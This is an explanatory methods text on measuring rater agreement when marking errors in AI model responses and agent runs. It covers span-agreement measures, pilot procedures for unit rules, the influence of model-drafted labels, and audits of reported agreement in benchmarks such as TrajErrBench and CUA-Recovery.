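The three highest scores are based only on which words the raters marked. Whole-text alpha and marking alpha are almost the same as the corresponding versions of word-level kappa, although the difference can be larger when marked passages take up more of the text.

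Mathet and colleagues tested the measures with a program that damages a correct set of marks in controlled ways. It can shift boundaries, change labels, remove or split passages, or add false ones. For each kind of damage, they raised the severity from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and generated 40 sets of marks at each step. In their view, a good measure should fall steadily from 1 towards 0 as the severity increases.

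Gamma did this in nearly every test. When the program split passages repeatedly, gamma fell from 1 to about 0.2, while kappa on words and whole-text alpha stayed at 1. As the program removed passages, gamma fell almost to zero. In the later test of gamma-cat, when only the boundaries shifted, gamma-cat stayed at 1 up to a severity of 0.55 and was still above 0.9 at 0.8. Label alpha had dropped to about 0.5 at that severity, although the simulated raters had made no labelling mistakes.

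Gamma's creators built the testing program and designed it for tasks where small passages matter as much as large ones. They disclose this and have published the code, but the tests favour a measure based on the same assumption. A project that wants to know how much of a response is unsupported may prefer a measure that gives long passages more weight.

Some of their criticism concerns an older version of whole-text alpha, which squares the length of each mismatch. Under that version, missing a ten-word passage counts 100 times as much as missing a single word. Agreement can also fall when the raters' passages line up better. If two raters mark 100-word passages with different labels, the mismatch is 80² + 2 × 20² = 7,200 when the passages start 20 words apart, but 100² = 10,000 when they are in exactly the same place.

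Krippendorff's revised version doesn't square the lengths. When the passages line up, the mismatch falls from 120 words to 100 and agreement rises, as it should. The old version's negative scores in the tests are therefore weak evidence about the revised one. The revised version still can't detect splits, but whole-unit alpha can, and the 2015 comparison doesn't include it.

### Choices that change gamma

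Gamma's result depends on the penalty for mismatched labels relative to the penalty for mismatched positions. The standard setting adds the two with equal weight. In the bridge example, if the penalty for a label mismatch were 0.2 instead of 1, pairing A's long passage with the medal clause would have a total penalty of 0.23, less than the 0.29 for pairing it with "an Italian engineer". The passage would then be matched to the medal clause, and gamma-cat would no longer be 1. Researchers should report these settings and choose them before seeing the results.

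Mathet and colleagues recommend drawing the random marks from all the texts in a project, because the labels in a single text partly reflect its content. They describe a project with three equally common labels and one text that contains only two of them, in equal shares. Chance agreement is 50% when calculated from that text alone and 33% when calculated from the whole project. If two raters agree on 80% of the labels in that text, the chance-corrected agreement is 0.60 in the first case and 0.70 in the second.

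For model responses, the two baselines also differ in whether they preserve the position of marks. If errors usually occur near the end of a response, marks from different responses of similar length will often line up by chance. Moving marks around within one response removes this pattern from the baseline, which lowers the agreement expected by chance and makes the same observed agreement look better.

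If neither rater marks anything in a response, they agree completely, but gamma can't be calculated because it requires dividing by the number of marked passages, which is zero. As with runs in which raters find no fault, agreement on whether there is any error should be reported as a separate number.

Gamma also has no accepted threshold for good agreement, as James notes, so the cut-offs people use for kappa don't apply to a score of 0.46. Gamma is more useful for comparing rounds of the same project with the same settings. The alignment may help raters more than the score, because it lists the passages they matched, labelled differently or missed.

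## Reducing disagreement about units before labelling begins

Raters learn most from a list of their mismatched units while they can still change the rules. If they have already labelled a thousand agent runs under a vague rule, fixing it means labelling many of those runs again. A pilot round, in which raters try the rule on a small sample, finds most of the vague spots earlier. The full procedure has eight steps:

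1. State what the grades are for.
2. Write a rule for where a unit starts and ends, when to split or merge, and what to skip.
3. Have the raters independently divide and grade a small, varied sample.
4. Sort their disagreements by type.
5. Revise the rule.
6. Test it on fresh material.
7. Freeze it.
8. Start labelling.

Much of this is textbook advice. *Achieving Reliability*, a chapter on coding texts, advises researchers to bring in a second coder, calculate agreement, inspect the disagreements, refine the scheme and repeat until agreement is adequate. The steps above add a separate check of the units and a final test on material that nobody has discussed.

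### Writing the first version

The purpose of the grades determines which disagreements matter. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had translators correct error marks placed by a model. The translators often moved a mark by a few characters, which didn't affect the score but was slow because they had to delete the old mark and draw a new one. Zouhar and colleagues therefore suggest telling raters to leave marks that are roughly right. The exact position would matter more if the marks were going to train a program to locate errors.

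A rule on when to merge marked passages can also save time. *Error Span Annotation* suggests telling raters not to mark several passages for a single grammatical fault, which would stop them from penalising the fault more than once.

The rule "one idea per unit" is too vague. Hruschka, Schwartz and colleagues (2004), in *Reliability in Coding Open-Ended Data*, describe dividing interviews into such "idea units", but point out that people digress, backtrack and mix topics, which also happens in reasoning traces. In *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016), annotators restated each marked passage as one simple statement where they could, which is a useful check. A passage that can't be restated this way may contain two units or only part of one.

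Suppose a project wants to tell developers how often an agent makes mistakes and which steps contain them. The first version of its rule might be:

> A step is one action by an agent, with the reasoning before it and the result after it. The final answer counts as an action. Delegating work is a step, and so is each action by the agent that receives it. Skip user messages and automatic status messages. Mark a step wrong if it contains a mistake.

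One rule for raters is to assign each output to the action that produced it. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a program that locates failures, and they allowed only a model's own actions as answers. They had to drop two of the Who&When runs because the human labels pointed to terminal output. Both runs would probably have been usable if the original raters had been given this rule.

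### Choosing the pilot sample

A random pilot can easily miss the awkward cases. If 5% of runs contain delegated work, a pilot of 20 runs has a 36% chance of containing none. It's better to choose a pilot that includes short and long runs, successes and failures, and every tool and file format in the collection.

The pilot raters should be the people who will do the labelling, or people with similar knowledge. The rule's authors are poor test subjects because they remember decisions they never wrote down. Raters shouldn't talk to one another until everyone has finished, because talking would hide the disagreements that the pilot is meant to reveal.

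### Sorting the disagreements

| Type | Example from an agent run | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | One rater grades a "still working" message and the other skips it | The list of what to skip |
| Number | One rater counts two simultaneous calls as one step and the other as two | The rule for splitting and merging |
| Boundary | Both raters find two steps but put a sentence of reasoning in different ones | The rule for where a step starts and ends |
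| Label | Both raters grade the same step, but only one fails it | The definition of a mistake |

It helps to check for them in this order, since disagreements about units carry over into the labels.

*A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German* (2020) shows why the types need separate figures. Annotators marked claims and premises in students' peer reviews without being given passages in advance. For text that contained no argument, agreement was 85.72% on the type but 35.90% on the boundaries. The two scores measure different things, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a rule for where such text ends would probably have helped more than a better definition of "no argument".

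### Two disagreements and a revised rule

Now suppose the pilot of the sample rule produces two disagreements.

In one run, the agent sends a single message with two calls, one for the temperature in Oslo and one for Bergen, but gives the wrong country for Bergen. Rater A counts the message as one step and fails it, while Rater B counts each call as a step and fails only the Bergen call. They disagree because "one action" could mean the message or the call. Developers want to know where the mistake is, so the project decides to count each call as a step.

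The other disagreement comes from a version of the web-shop run. The agent writes that the fault could be in the postcode lookup or in the table of fees, and opens the lookup first. Rater A marks this as a mistake because the lookup works. Rater B marks no mistake until the agent decides that the lookup is at fault. The raters have the same steps but disagree about how to label this one.

In *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026), raters mark an error only when the agent "has settled on a flawed direction". Under this rule, Rater B is right, because an agent that explores several hypotheses hasn't made an error, even if some of them are wrong.

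The rule still leaves raters to judge when an agent has settled. In the shop run, that could be step 3, where the agent states its diagnosis, or step 7, where it rewrites the lookup. The revised version below adds a test for this, which isn't part of *TrajAudit*:

> A step is one tool call, with the reasoning that led to it and its result. A message without a call, such as the final answer, is also a step. If one message makes several calls, each call is a step, and a mistake in their shared reasoning counts once, on the first call it affects. Delegating work is a step, and so is each step of the agent that receives the work, but the delegated work is not graded again as a whole. User messages and automatic status messages are not graded. A step is wrong if it contains a mistake. A wrong hypothesis counts as a mistake only once the agent states it as a conclusion or makes a change that depends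 on it.

By this test, the agent in the shop run settles at step 3. The written rule should include the Bergen call and the shop run as examples so that raters who join later can see what the wording is for.

### Testing and freezing the rule

Testing the new wording requires fresh runs, because the raters have already discussed the Bergen call and will agree about it next time even if the wording is unclear.

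Repeating the test until agreement looks good enough can also produce a passing result by chance. Suppose true agreement is 0.70, the target is 0.80, and the pilot estimates vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.07. One round has about an 8% chance of reaching the target. Over eight rounds, the chance that at least one does is 47%, even if the revisions between rounds don't improve agreement. A project should therefore choose its target in advance and keep one sample aside for a final test.

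*Automatic Analysis of Substantiation in Scientific Peer Reviews* (2023) kept its pilot separate from the final labelling. Fourteen people tried an early version of the guidelines, and the researchers used their work only to improve the wording. Three annotators later labelled the final dataset, and the researchers measured their agreement on 55 reviews that all three had marked.

Freezing the rule ensures that everyone labels under the same version. If an unforeseen case forces a change, the team has to find and relabel the earlier items it affects. Otherwise, a difference between early and late runs could come from the change in the rule rather than from the agents.

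### Four ways to produce the units

Projects use four main arrangements to avoid having raters find the units themselves during the main labelling, and each tends to fail differently.

| Arrangement | Main cost | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|
| A program divides the material | Writing and checking the program | Everyone receives the same bad cuts |
| One expert divides it and others label | An expert's full reading of every item | The expert's habits go untested |
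| A model drafts the marks and people correct them | Running the model, plus a careful reading by each person | People drift towards the draft |
| Raters mark freely and then settle their differences | At least two full readings, plus the discussion | Raters miss errors, mark too much or defer to a colleague |

Using a program takes the least effort and suits material with reliable markers, such as the recorded events of an agent run. But its mistakes don't show up in agreement figures, because every rater receives the same units. Someone has to read a sample of the output from each model and format to catch errors like the one in Cochran's segmenter.

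#### One expert supplies the units

Campbell, Quincy and colleagues (2013), in *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews*, used an expert to divide their material, 101 interviews about economic policy research. Their early attempts failed because the two coders, a professor who knew the subject and a student assistant, marked different amounts of text for the same theme. One would mark a paragraph, and the other would also include the two or three paragraphs before it for context.

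The professor bracketed and coded passages in each trial interview, then removed the codes but left the brackets. The assistant coded the bracketed passages, so both coders used the same units.

The assistant could also tell from the brackets that each passage contained something worth coding. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate agreement but weren't very worried, because the two coders had mostly disagreed about how much text to mark, not about whether a theme was present. They suggest that two experts could divide the same interview and compare the results. In a grading project, this check on the expert's habits would take little work because it needs only a sample.

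#### Free marking and adjudication

Of the four arrangements, only free marking shows whether raters find the same units unaided. It can be quick on short texts. In *Error Span Annotation*, the median time per paragraph was 29 seconds when raters marked only the severity of errors, and 38 seconds when they also chose an error type. Agent runs take far longer, at 27 minutes per run for Who&When.

Marking can be poor even after several pilots. *Real-World Summarization* ran three before its main study and spent almost £800 on annotation in total, but only 24% of annotators passed the attention checks, which tested whether they noticed an obvious error. Experts reviewed a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly more than half. The researchers suspect that annotators who couldn't quickly find a statement in the long source text marked it as false. If so, a search tool or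 a shorter source would have helped annotators more than another definition.

After labelling, *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* settled differences between raters by majority vote, with discussion only for cases where a majority was impossible because both the boundaries and the labels differed. Majority voting takes little effort, but it can discard the judgment of the one rater who noticed a subtle error.

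*TrajAudit* used a more careful process to find the earliest decisive error in 102 failed coding runs. Three experts each drafted criteria, then combined them into one guideline. Two of them labelled every run independently, with a kappa of 0.78 before they discussed their mismatches. If they couldn't agree, the third expert labelled the run alone before hearing their arguments and joining the discussion, which makes deference less likely. TraceElephant's agreement figure also comes from before its experts' consensus rounds.

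That kappa applies to an unusually clean set of runs. Wang, Xie and Huo started with 500 and removed those with ambiguous tasks or with tests for requirements that the task didn't mention. They then dropped every run that failed more than one test, which cut the number from 364 to 102. This removed most failures with several causes, where raters would have had the most trouble naming one step. The raters had also helped write the guideline.

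In 30 randomly chosen runs, the annotators replaced the labelled step with a corrected one and let the agent continue, and it succeeded every time. This is good evidence that the labelled steps mattered, but it doesn't confirm that they were the earliest decisive errors, because correcting an earlier step might also have worked.

### How a shared draft can raise agreement

When two raters correct the same draft, they can agree because both accepted it. Suppose that two raters working alone each find the critical step in 60% of runs and choose the same step in 50%. A model's draft identifies the critical step in 40% of runs, and each rater's own choice matches the draft in 40%. If both raters see the draft, and each accepts it without checking in 70% of runs, chosen at random separately for each rater, their agreement rises from 50% to about 70%, but each rater's accuracy falls from 60% to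 46%.

The drafts clearly influenced the translators in Zouhar and colleagues' study. They marked 0.45 errors per segment without a draft and 1.63 with one, close to the 1.51 that the model had marked by itself. The correlation between scores calculated from different translators' marks rose from 0.33 to 0.67, which the paper attributes to the draft. The correlation between the overall scores that the translators chose themselves also rose, from 0.38 to 0.53. The drafts reduced the time per segment only slightly, from 58 seconds to 52.

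This doesn't show that the translators simply trusted the model. The researchers planted errors that the draft left unmarked, and translators with a draft caught 71% of them, compared with 56% for translators without one. The planted errors were often absurd, though, such as squirrels appearing in a sentence about a meeting, so the test is weak evidence about subtle ones. The assisted scores also matched a separate set of expert labels better than the unassisted scores did, so some of the extra marks probably identified real errors that translators without a draft had missed.

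*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) provides stronger evidence that drafts can lower quality. Five trained students labelled the grammar of 360 sentences. For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned one student to work from scratch, another to review the result, and two others to each correct the output of a different program. The remaining student then compared the finished versions without knowing where they came from.

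When the versions differed, the judges preferred the one that began with a person 57% to 64% of the time. This rose to 74% to 85% when a reviewer had accepted an answer that only one of the programs gave, and fell to 52% to 58% when both programs gave the same answer.

The drafts also inflated the programs' scores. One program scored 82% against labels drafted by a person and 89% against labels it had drafted itself. A benchmark built from one model's drafts could inflate that model's score in the same way. Zouhar and colleagues saw a possible case of this when a translation system built on GPT-4 ranked first in an evaluation where GPT-4 had drafted the error marks.

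*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023) found no such loss. People who corrected a program's grammatical analysis worked faster and agreed more with each other than people who started from scratch, and their work was of the same quality. But the study attributes the higher agreement to the influence of the draft, so higher agreement isn't evidence of better judgement, even when a draft does no harm.

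In both grammar studies, the annotators labelled words whose boundaries were already fixed, so neither study tested a draft that divides the text. Such a draft might influence raters more, because a rater who sees one reasonable division has little reason to look for another, but this is a guess.

#### Model drafts for agent runs

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that work through a command line. Their 1,794 runs contained more than 63,000 steps, each with one piece of reasoning and one action. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels with supporting evidence. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, two of four annotators then read the whole run, checked the evidence and chose the final labels.

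Kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. It was 0.83 for the cause of the failure. With partial credit for close answers, it was at least 0.94 for three positions: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. These figures are very high for a task on which experts elsewhere disagreed a lot. But both annotators had the same draft, so their labels were not fully independent, even though they worked separately. Zhao and colleagues stress that people verified every label, which makes careless errors less likely but doesn't remove the draft's influence.

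Jin and colleagues relied on models even more in building the training data for *ReCast*. In each of 1,496 failed runs, three models named the step that caused the failure. All the valid answers matched for 766 runs, and two of the three models agreed on another 346. People reviewed only the remaining 384, about a quarter of the total.

This saves a lot of work, but nobody checks for mistakes that the models share. In Shen and colleagues' study, two models that nearly always gave the same answer both reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. People should therefore also review a random sample of the unanimous cases.

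A project can measure how much its model's drafts influence raters by having some raters label a random sample from scratch. If these raters find far fewer units than those who saw the draft, or often choose different steps, some of the agreement between assisted raters comes from the draft. Raters can also record their own answer before they see the draft, though this saves less time. Berzak and colleagues' results suggest a compromise in which a project runs two differently built models, shows the draft only where they agree, and has people start from scratch elsewhere.

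### Measured improvement and common advice

There is little evidence that training, examples or revised guidelines make raters agree better on units. Most studies describe the procedure and report agreement only at the end.

Campbell and colleagues write that reliability improved once the professor supplied the units, but they give no figure for the improvement. They were also rewriting their codes and definitions, and they used a new interview for each of 11 trials. Agreement eventually levelled off at 54% for all codes and 65% for the main ones.

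Agreement then rose to 96% and 97% when the professor and the assistant discussed their differences. They were settling disagreements over text they had already coded, so the rise doesn't mean that the rule had improved. The assistant gave way in 69% of the cases they resolved. Campbell and colleagues think this reflects the professor's greater knowledge, but concede that they can't rule out the effect of his authority.

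The largest measured gain comes from *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Alpha for three annotators rose from 0.018 in the first practice set to 0.454 in the third. The sharpest rise followed a new rule that limited which content counted as controversial, which supports deciding early what annotators should skip. But the annotators had also gained practice by then, and no comparison group kept the old guidelines. The figures also measure agreement on labels rather than on units.

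Two other studies measured agreement only before or only after trying to improve it. *Introducing Rhetorical Parallelism Detection* (2023) attributes part of its low agreement to vague guidelines. The guidelines were then rewritten, but agreement under the new version had not yet been measured. In *ArgRewrite V.2* (2022), three experts practised on seven essays, discussed their disagreements and then coded five new essays as a pilot. They reached substantial agreement, and agreed better on two broad categories than on nine detailed ones. The study has no agreement figure from before the training, so we can't tell how much the training helped.

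A proper test would randomly assign raters to the old or the revised rule, give both groups the same new material, and compare agreement on boundaries within each group. Campbell and colleagues propose, but didn't run, a related experiment in which the same two people would code an interview twice, once with brackets around only the key words and once with brackets that also include the context. A large difference in agreement would show that the choice of units affects the labels.

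Until someone runs such tests, the case for the pilot procedure rests mostly on common sense. A pilot is still worth running, because it can reveal that two raters count parallel calls differently, even if the revised rule doesn't fix the problem.

### When to change the unit, train the raters or keep several answers

A revised rule won't fix every disagreement. Raters can find out what kind of problem they have by exchanging written explanations for the items on which they differ. This is better than starting with a discussion, because a junior rater is less likely to give way before explaining their choice.

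If both raters can point to wording that supports their answer, the rule is at fault. If raters keep disagreeing about the same kind of item after the rule is revised, the unit probably needs to change. Campbell's coders disagreed about how much background to include. A grading project could solve this by having raters mark the shortest passage that contains the fault and record the context separately. If raters still disagree about boundaries but the score doesn't depend on them, a larger unit will save time.

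Training makes more sense when the rule is clear and one rater keeps departing from it or admits missing something. In the enthymeme study, one annotator's work was inconsistent, particularly towards the end of each set. The researchers suspected tiredness or overload and left this person out of the final phase, though shorter sessions would have been another option. Rewriting the rule because of one tired rater could make it worse for the others.

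Some disagreements remain even when both raters understand the rule, know the facts and can see why the other chose differently. This can easily happen when a failed run has more than one cause. The project should then keep both answers with their explanations and record which rater gave each. A fixed rule can still pick one answer for a particular score.

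## Judging whether reported agreement can be trusted

A kappa of 0.8 in a paper's abstract can mean very different things. Five checks usually show how far to trust it, though most require reading the methods section or an appendix.

| Check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| What exactly did the raters agree on? | A figure for labels or whole runs passes for a figure about units |
| Did each rater find the units alone? | Some of the agreement comes from a shared division or draft |
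| Did the researchers measure agreement before any discussion? | Campbell's coders went from 54% to 96% by talking, with no change in the rule |
| Which cases did the researchers remove? | The figure describes only the easier cases |
| How uncertain is the figure? | A lucky sample passes for a good rule |

The first check is whether one figure covers several kinds of material. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes four people who rated the coherence of a computer character's replies on a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.786 for all the replies and 0.794 for those that addressed the question, but only 0.097 for evasive replies, which made up about half the data. The raters agreed that evasive replies were generally bad, which kept the overall figure high, but they couldn't agree on which were worse. A grading project that mixes short and long runs, or good and bad models, can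 have the same problem.

### Auditing TrajErrBench

After their pilot study, Qi and colleagues built TrajErrBench, a benchmark of 486 failed agent runs. It has 400 customer-service runs from τ²-Bench and 86 coding runs from SWE-Bench Pro. Each run has one critical step, defined as in Who&When.

The researchers trained 20 raters on separate runs. Three raters labelled each run independently, explained their choice and cited evidence for it. They also recorded the phase of the agent's work the mistake belonged to, such as planning or reasoning, and what it contradicted, such as the task instructions or an earlier result. An answer became the final label if at least two of the three raters gave it.

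| | Customer service | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 400 | 86 |
| Average steps per run | 29.3 | 119.7 |
| Pairs of raters who chose the same step | 91.2% | 66.7% |
| Fleiss's kappa: critical step | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Fleiss's kappa: phase | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Fleiss's kappa: what the mistake contradicted | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The runs were already divided into steps, so these figures measure agreement on choosing a step and describing the mistake. The raters agreed much more on where the customer-service agents went wrong than on what the mistake contradicted. Qi and colleagues took a majority vote and don't mention any discussion between raters, so the kappas pass the third check. The drafts and the removed runs are harder to assess.

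#### Three drafts for every rater

Before the raters started, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each proposed a critical step for every run. The models had the correct task specification and details of the failure, such as which tests failed. The raters saw the same information and all three proposals, so some of their agreement could come from the proposals, as with other drafted labels.

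| Model | Drafts that match the final label: customer service | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.2% | 55.8% |

Raters could have chosen from the three models' drafts instead of searching the run themselves, even though, as Qi and colleagues point out, no single model consistently determined the labels. The percentages don't rule this out, because the share of final labels that match at least one draft could be anywhere from 56% to 100% for coding and from 77% to 100% for customer service. The exact shares would be useful, as would a sample of runs labelled without drafts.

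Qi and colleagues also tested the same three models, among others, on the benchmark, this time without the correct specification or the failure details. There is no clear sign that drafting helped them. GPT-5.4's drafts matched the coding labels most often, but it came sixth of the seven models the researchers tested by direct prompting on those runs.

#### The 24 missing runs

The three raters labelled 110 coding runs. On 24 of them, each rater chose a different step, so there was no majority label. Qi and colleagues disclose in an appendix that they removed these runs and calculated agreement on the other 86.

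The effect of the removal can be worked out from the published figures. Three raters form three pairs per run, so 86 runs have 258 pairs, of which 172 (66.7%) match. A run contributes three matching pairs if all the raters agree and one if only two do. To give 172 matching pairs, all three raters must have agreed on 43 runs and only two on the other 43. The removed runs contribute no matching pairs.

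| How the raters split | Runs | Pairs | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 43 | 129 | 129 |
| Two agreed | 43 | 129 | 43 |
| None agreed | 24 | 72 | 0 |
| Total | 110 | 330 | 172 |

Over all 110 runs, the agreement is 172/330, or 52.1%. All three raters agreed on only 39% of the runs.

Removing runs without a majority raises agreement even when raters are guessing. If three raters each pick at random from ten plausible steps, any two of them match 10% of the time. At least two of the three match in 28% of runs, and within those runs the pairwise agreement is 36%. It can't be below 33%, because at least one of the three pairs matches in every remaining run.

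Leaving the 24 disputed runs out of the answer key makes sense, because they have no agreed answer to compare a model's answer with. But they belong in the agreement figure, which should show how hard it is for people to find the critical step. Anyone who uses an automatic grader on new coding runs will also encounter disputed cases, which made up 22% of the runs here.

#### Two figures that don't fit

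In the main text, Qi and colleagues write that majority voting produced "usable labels" for 98.2% of the customer-service runs and 91.9% of the coding runs. According to the appendix, these percentages are for the label recording what the mistake contradicted. But the main text gives them after describing how raters identified the critical step, so a reader would naturally assume they refer to that step.

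The appendix is almost certainly right. All 86 coding runs have a majority for the critical step, and 79 of 86 is 91.9%. The published breakdown of what the mistakes contradicted (73.4%, 24.1% and 2.5%) also fits 58, 19 and 2 runs out of 79. For the critical step, 86 of the original 110 coding runs (78%) were usable.

The appendix also gives the coding kappa more precisely as 0.674, which is higher than the 66.7% of pairs that matched. Artstein and Poesio explain that a chance-corrected coefficient is always below the observed agreement unless agreement is perfect, so the two figures can't both come from the same labels by the usual formula. The discrepancy is too small to matter much, but it means the kappa for all 110 runs can't be recovered exactly, although it can't be above 0.52.

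The labels may still be right, but the support for them differs greatly between the two parts of the benchmark. Raters agreed closely on the customer-service labels, though drafts may have influenced that agreement. On half of the coding labels, a rater dissented. Nobody tested the labels with restarts like those in Shen and colleagues' study.

### Agreement that a task failed

A paper can also report agreement on an easier question than the one its benchmark depends on. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that operate a computer can recover from their own mistakes. The researchers took 619 failed runs, found the step that caused each failure, and let an agent take over up to 25 steps later. Errors in locating that step would change where the tests start and affect findings such as the median delay of 17 steps before a mistake becomes visible.

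Ten graduate students marked the step that caused the failure, the step where it became visible, the type of error, and whether the agent had met each requirement of the task. For three of the six agents, a second student independently labelled 30% of the runs. The published agreement covers only whether the agent completed the task.

| Agent | Agreement on completion | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.7% | 0.88 |
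| EvoCUA-32B | 89.2% | 0.77 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 98.6% | 0.86 |

These kappas don't measure whether raters agree on the critical step. In the web-shop run, every rater would agree that the agent failed, even if one blamed step 3, another step 7 and a third step 12.

It is also unclear how independently the students found the steps. In the main text, Hu and colleagues describe a program that locates the cause by comparing the run with a correct solution, and people who then verify its result, but in the appendix the students mark the step themselves. If the students saw the program's answer first, even high agreement on the step would need the same caution as agreement on a draft.

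The completion figures in the table above, labelled as agreement between two people, may be mislabelled. The paper separately compares human judgements with those of a language model, on 43 Qwen tasks and 37 EvoCUA tasks. After rounding, agreement and kappa from that comparison match the table for both agents (the Qwen kappa can be calculated from the published pass rates). This might be a coincidence, or the table might show the comparison with the model. A reader who wants to rely on these figures should ask the researchers which comparison they come from.

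### Where 0.667 and 0.8 come from

Many papers treat 0.8 as good agreement and 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value. Artstein and Poesio trace both thresholds to a 1980 textbook by Krippendorff. Computational linguists adopted them through a 1996 article by Carletta. In Carletta's summary, values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow "tentative conclusions". Krippendorff had proposed the lower threshold very cautiously, and he later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

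Medical researchers often use a looser scale by Landis and Koch, on which values from 0.6 to 0.8 are "substantial". Qi and colleagues use that word for their coding kappa of 0.67, which barely reaches Krippendorff's lower limit. For all 110 runs, that kappa could be at most 0.52, which is below that limit.

Both limits are conventions for people who sort ready-made items into categories, and neither comes from an experiment showing that research goes wrong below it. A figure pooled across different kinds of items can also pass them when there is little agreement within each kind. In an invented example from Artstein, two people label 100 questions and 100 statements, some of which are offers. Alpha is 0.06 for the questions and 0.19 for the statements, but 0.70 for both together, because they can at least tell questions from statements.

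The limits make even less sense for boundaries. Artstein and Poesio compare two ways of dividing a text of 50 utterances.

| | Broad sections | Small units |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries marked by each rater | 3 | 19 |
| Boundaries in common | 2 | 16 |
| Utterances on which the raters differ | 2 | 6 |
| Kappa | 0.65 | 0.75 |

A project that requires a kappa of at least 0.667 would accept the small units and reject the broad sections, even though the raters who marked broad sections found the same two sections and put the boundary between them one utterance apart. Their kappa of 0.65 also depends on counting the start and end of the text as boundaries, which nobody could miss. Without those, it falls to −0.02.

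When partial matches count, the agreement score depends on the distance function. In another study by Artstein and Poesio, 18 people marked what words such as "it" referred to. Alpha for the same annotations was 0.64, 0.65 or 0.69, depending on how the researchers measured the overlap between two answers. Only 0.69 passes the 0.667 limit. The scores for the bridge response ranged from 0.33 to 0.96.

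James therefore recommends relative comparisons for measures of boundaries and spans. A project can compare against random marks, earlier rounds or a second group of raters. It can also test whether the disagreement changes the conclusion the grades are meant to support.

### Confidence intervals when units come in groups

Software often reports whether agreement is significantly better than chance. That is a very low standard, since trained raters should do much better than guessing. A confidence interval is more useful because it shows how much the agreement figure could vary with a different sample.

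The usual formulas assume independent items, but units from the same response are rarely independent. If two raters disagree about whether to keep the words "according to the manufacturer", they may disagree about every claim in the paragraph. Thirty claims from one response therefore provide less information than thirty from different responses.

A standard formula estimates how much less:

effective number of units = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

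Here n is the total number of units, m is the number per response, and r measures how strongly agreement on one unit in a response is related to agreement on the others. r is 0 if there is no relation and 1 if raters agree on either all of the units in a response or none of them.

Suppose two raters label 30 claims in each of 20 responses and agree on 80% of the 600 claims. If r is 0.2, those claims give only as much information as about 88 independent ones. The 95% interval is roughly 80% plus or minus 8 points, compared with 3 points if the claims were independent. Labelling another 30 claims in each response would raise the effective number to only 94, while labelling 30 claims in each of 20 new responses would double it to about 176.

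In practice, nobody has to estimate r. A bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data, takes the grouping into account if it draws whole responses:

1. Draw 20 responses at random from the 20, with repeats allowed.
2. Keep every unit and every rater's labels in each response drawn.
3. Recalculate the coefficient, including chance agreement.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

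The same method works for agent runs, and for boundary and span measures that have no simple formula. Software that draws individual claims or steps will produce too narrow an interval.

Three raters judged each of the 110 coding runs in TrajErrBench, giving 330 pairs of ratings, of which 52% agreed. If the pairs were independent, the interval for that agreement would be about 47% to 58%. Treating each run as one item widens it to about 45% to 60%, because a difficult run tends to make all three raters disagree with one another.

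Sometimes the groups are larger than a single run. Hu and colleagues' benchmark has 2,250 test states, but up to six come from the same failed run, and all the runs come from 100 tasks. A confidence interval for results on that benchmark should therefore be computed by resampling whole tasks.

A bootstrap also needs enough groups to draw from. With only ten, as in the brain-scan study, the interval is unreliable. Resampling runs keeps the raters fixed, so the interval doesn't show how agreement would change with different raters, and estimating that requires more raters.

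### Trying a different unit

Even perfect agreement doesn't show that a conclusion would hold if raters graded a different reasonable unit. In this invented comparison, two models answer the same questions, and no sentence contains more than one false claim.

| Per response | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 20 | 10 |
| Claims | 20 | 40 |
| False claims | 2 | 3 |
| Score by claim | 90% | 92.5% |
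| Score by sentence | 90% | 70% |

Model Q is ahead when graders score each claim but far behind when they score each sentence. A report that calls Q "more accurate" would be misleading. It could say that a smaller share of Q's claims are false, but that Q makes more false claims per response and puts them in fewer sentences.

To check for this, researchers can choose a second unit before seeing any scores, draw a random sample of questions, and have raters use that unit to regrade every model's responses to those questions. Raters shouldn't see the earlier grades. If different people do the regrading, some of the change could come from the raters rather than the unit, so it's best to assign raters to the two units at random.

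The project should then compare the models' scores and their order separately. If changing the unit lowers every model's score by ten points, the order stays the same, but the scores mean little unless the unit is reported with them. Two unrelated rankings of three models would match one time in six, so with that few models the project should also compare the gaps between them. A bootstrap that resamples whole questions, keeping all the models' responses to each, shows how often the order changes under either unit.

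When raters have labelled small units, a project can make a first estimate of agreement on larger units without regrading, for example by failing every sentence that contains a false claim. This shows the effect of the counting rule, but not what raters would have noticed or ignored if they had judged whole sentences.

Hu and colleagues scored agents on Odysseys, a set of 200 web tasks, both by whether they completed the whole task and by the weighted share of its requirements they met.

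| Agent | Whole task | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 82.1% | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.7% | 95.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 77.9% | 94.3% |

GPT 5.5 ranks first when scored by whole task and last when scored by requirements. But its whole-task lead over Claude Opus 4.8 is less than one task, so this reversal could easily be chance. On MyPCBench, a set of 184 desktop tasks, the three models stayed in the same order, but GPT 5.5's lead over Claude shrank from 16 points to 8.

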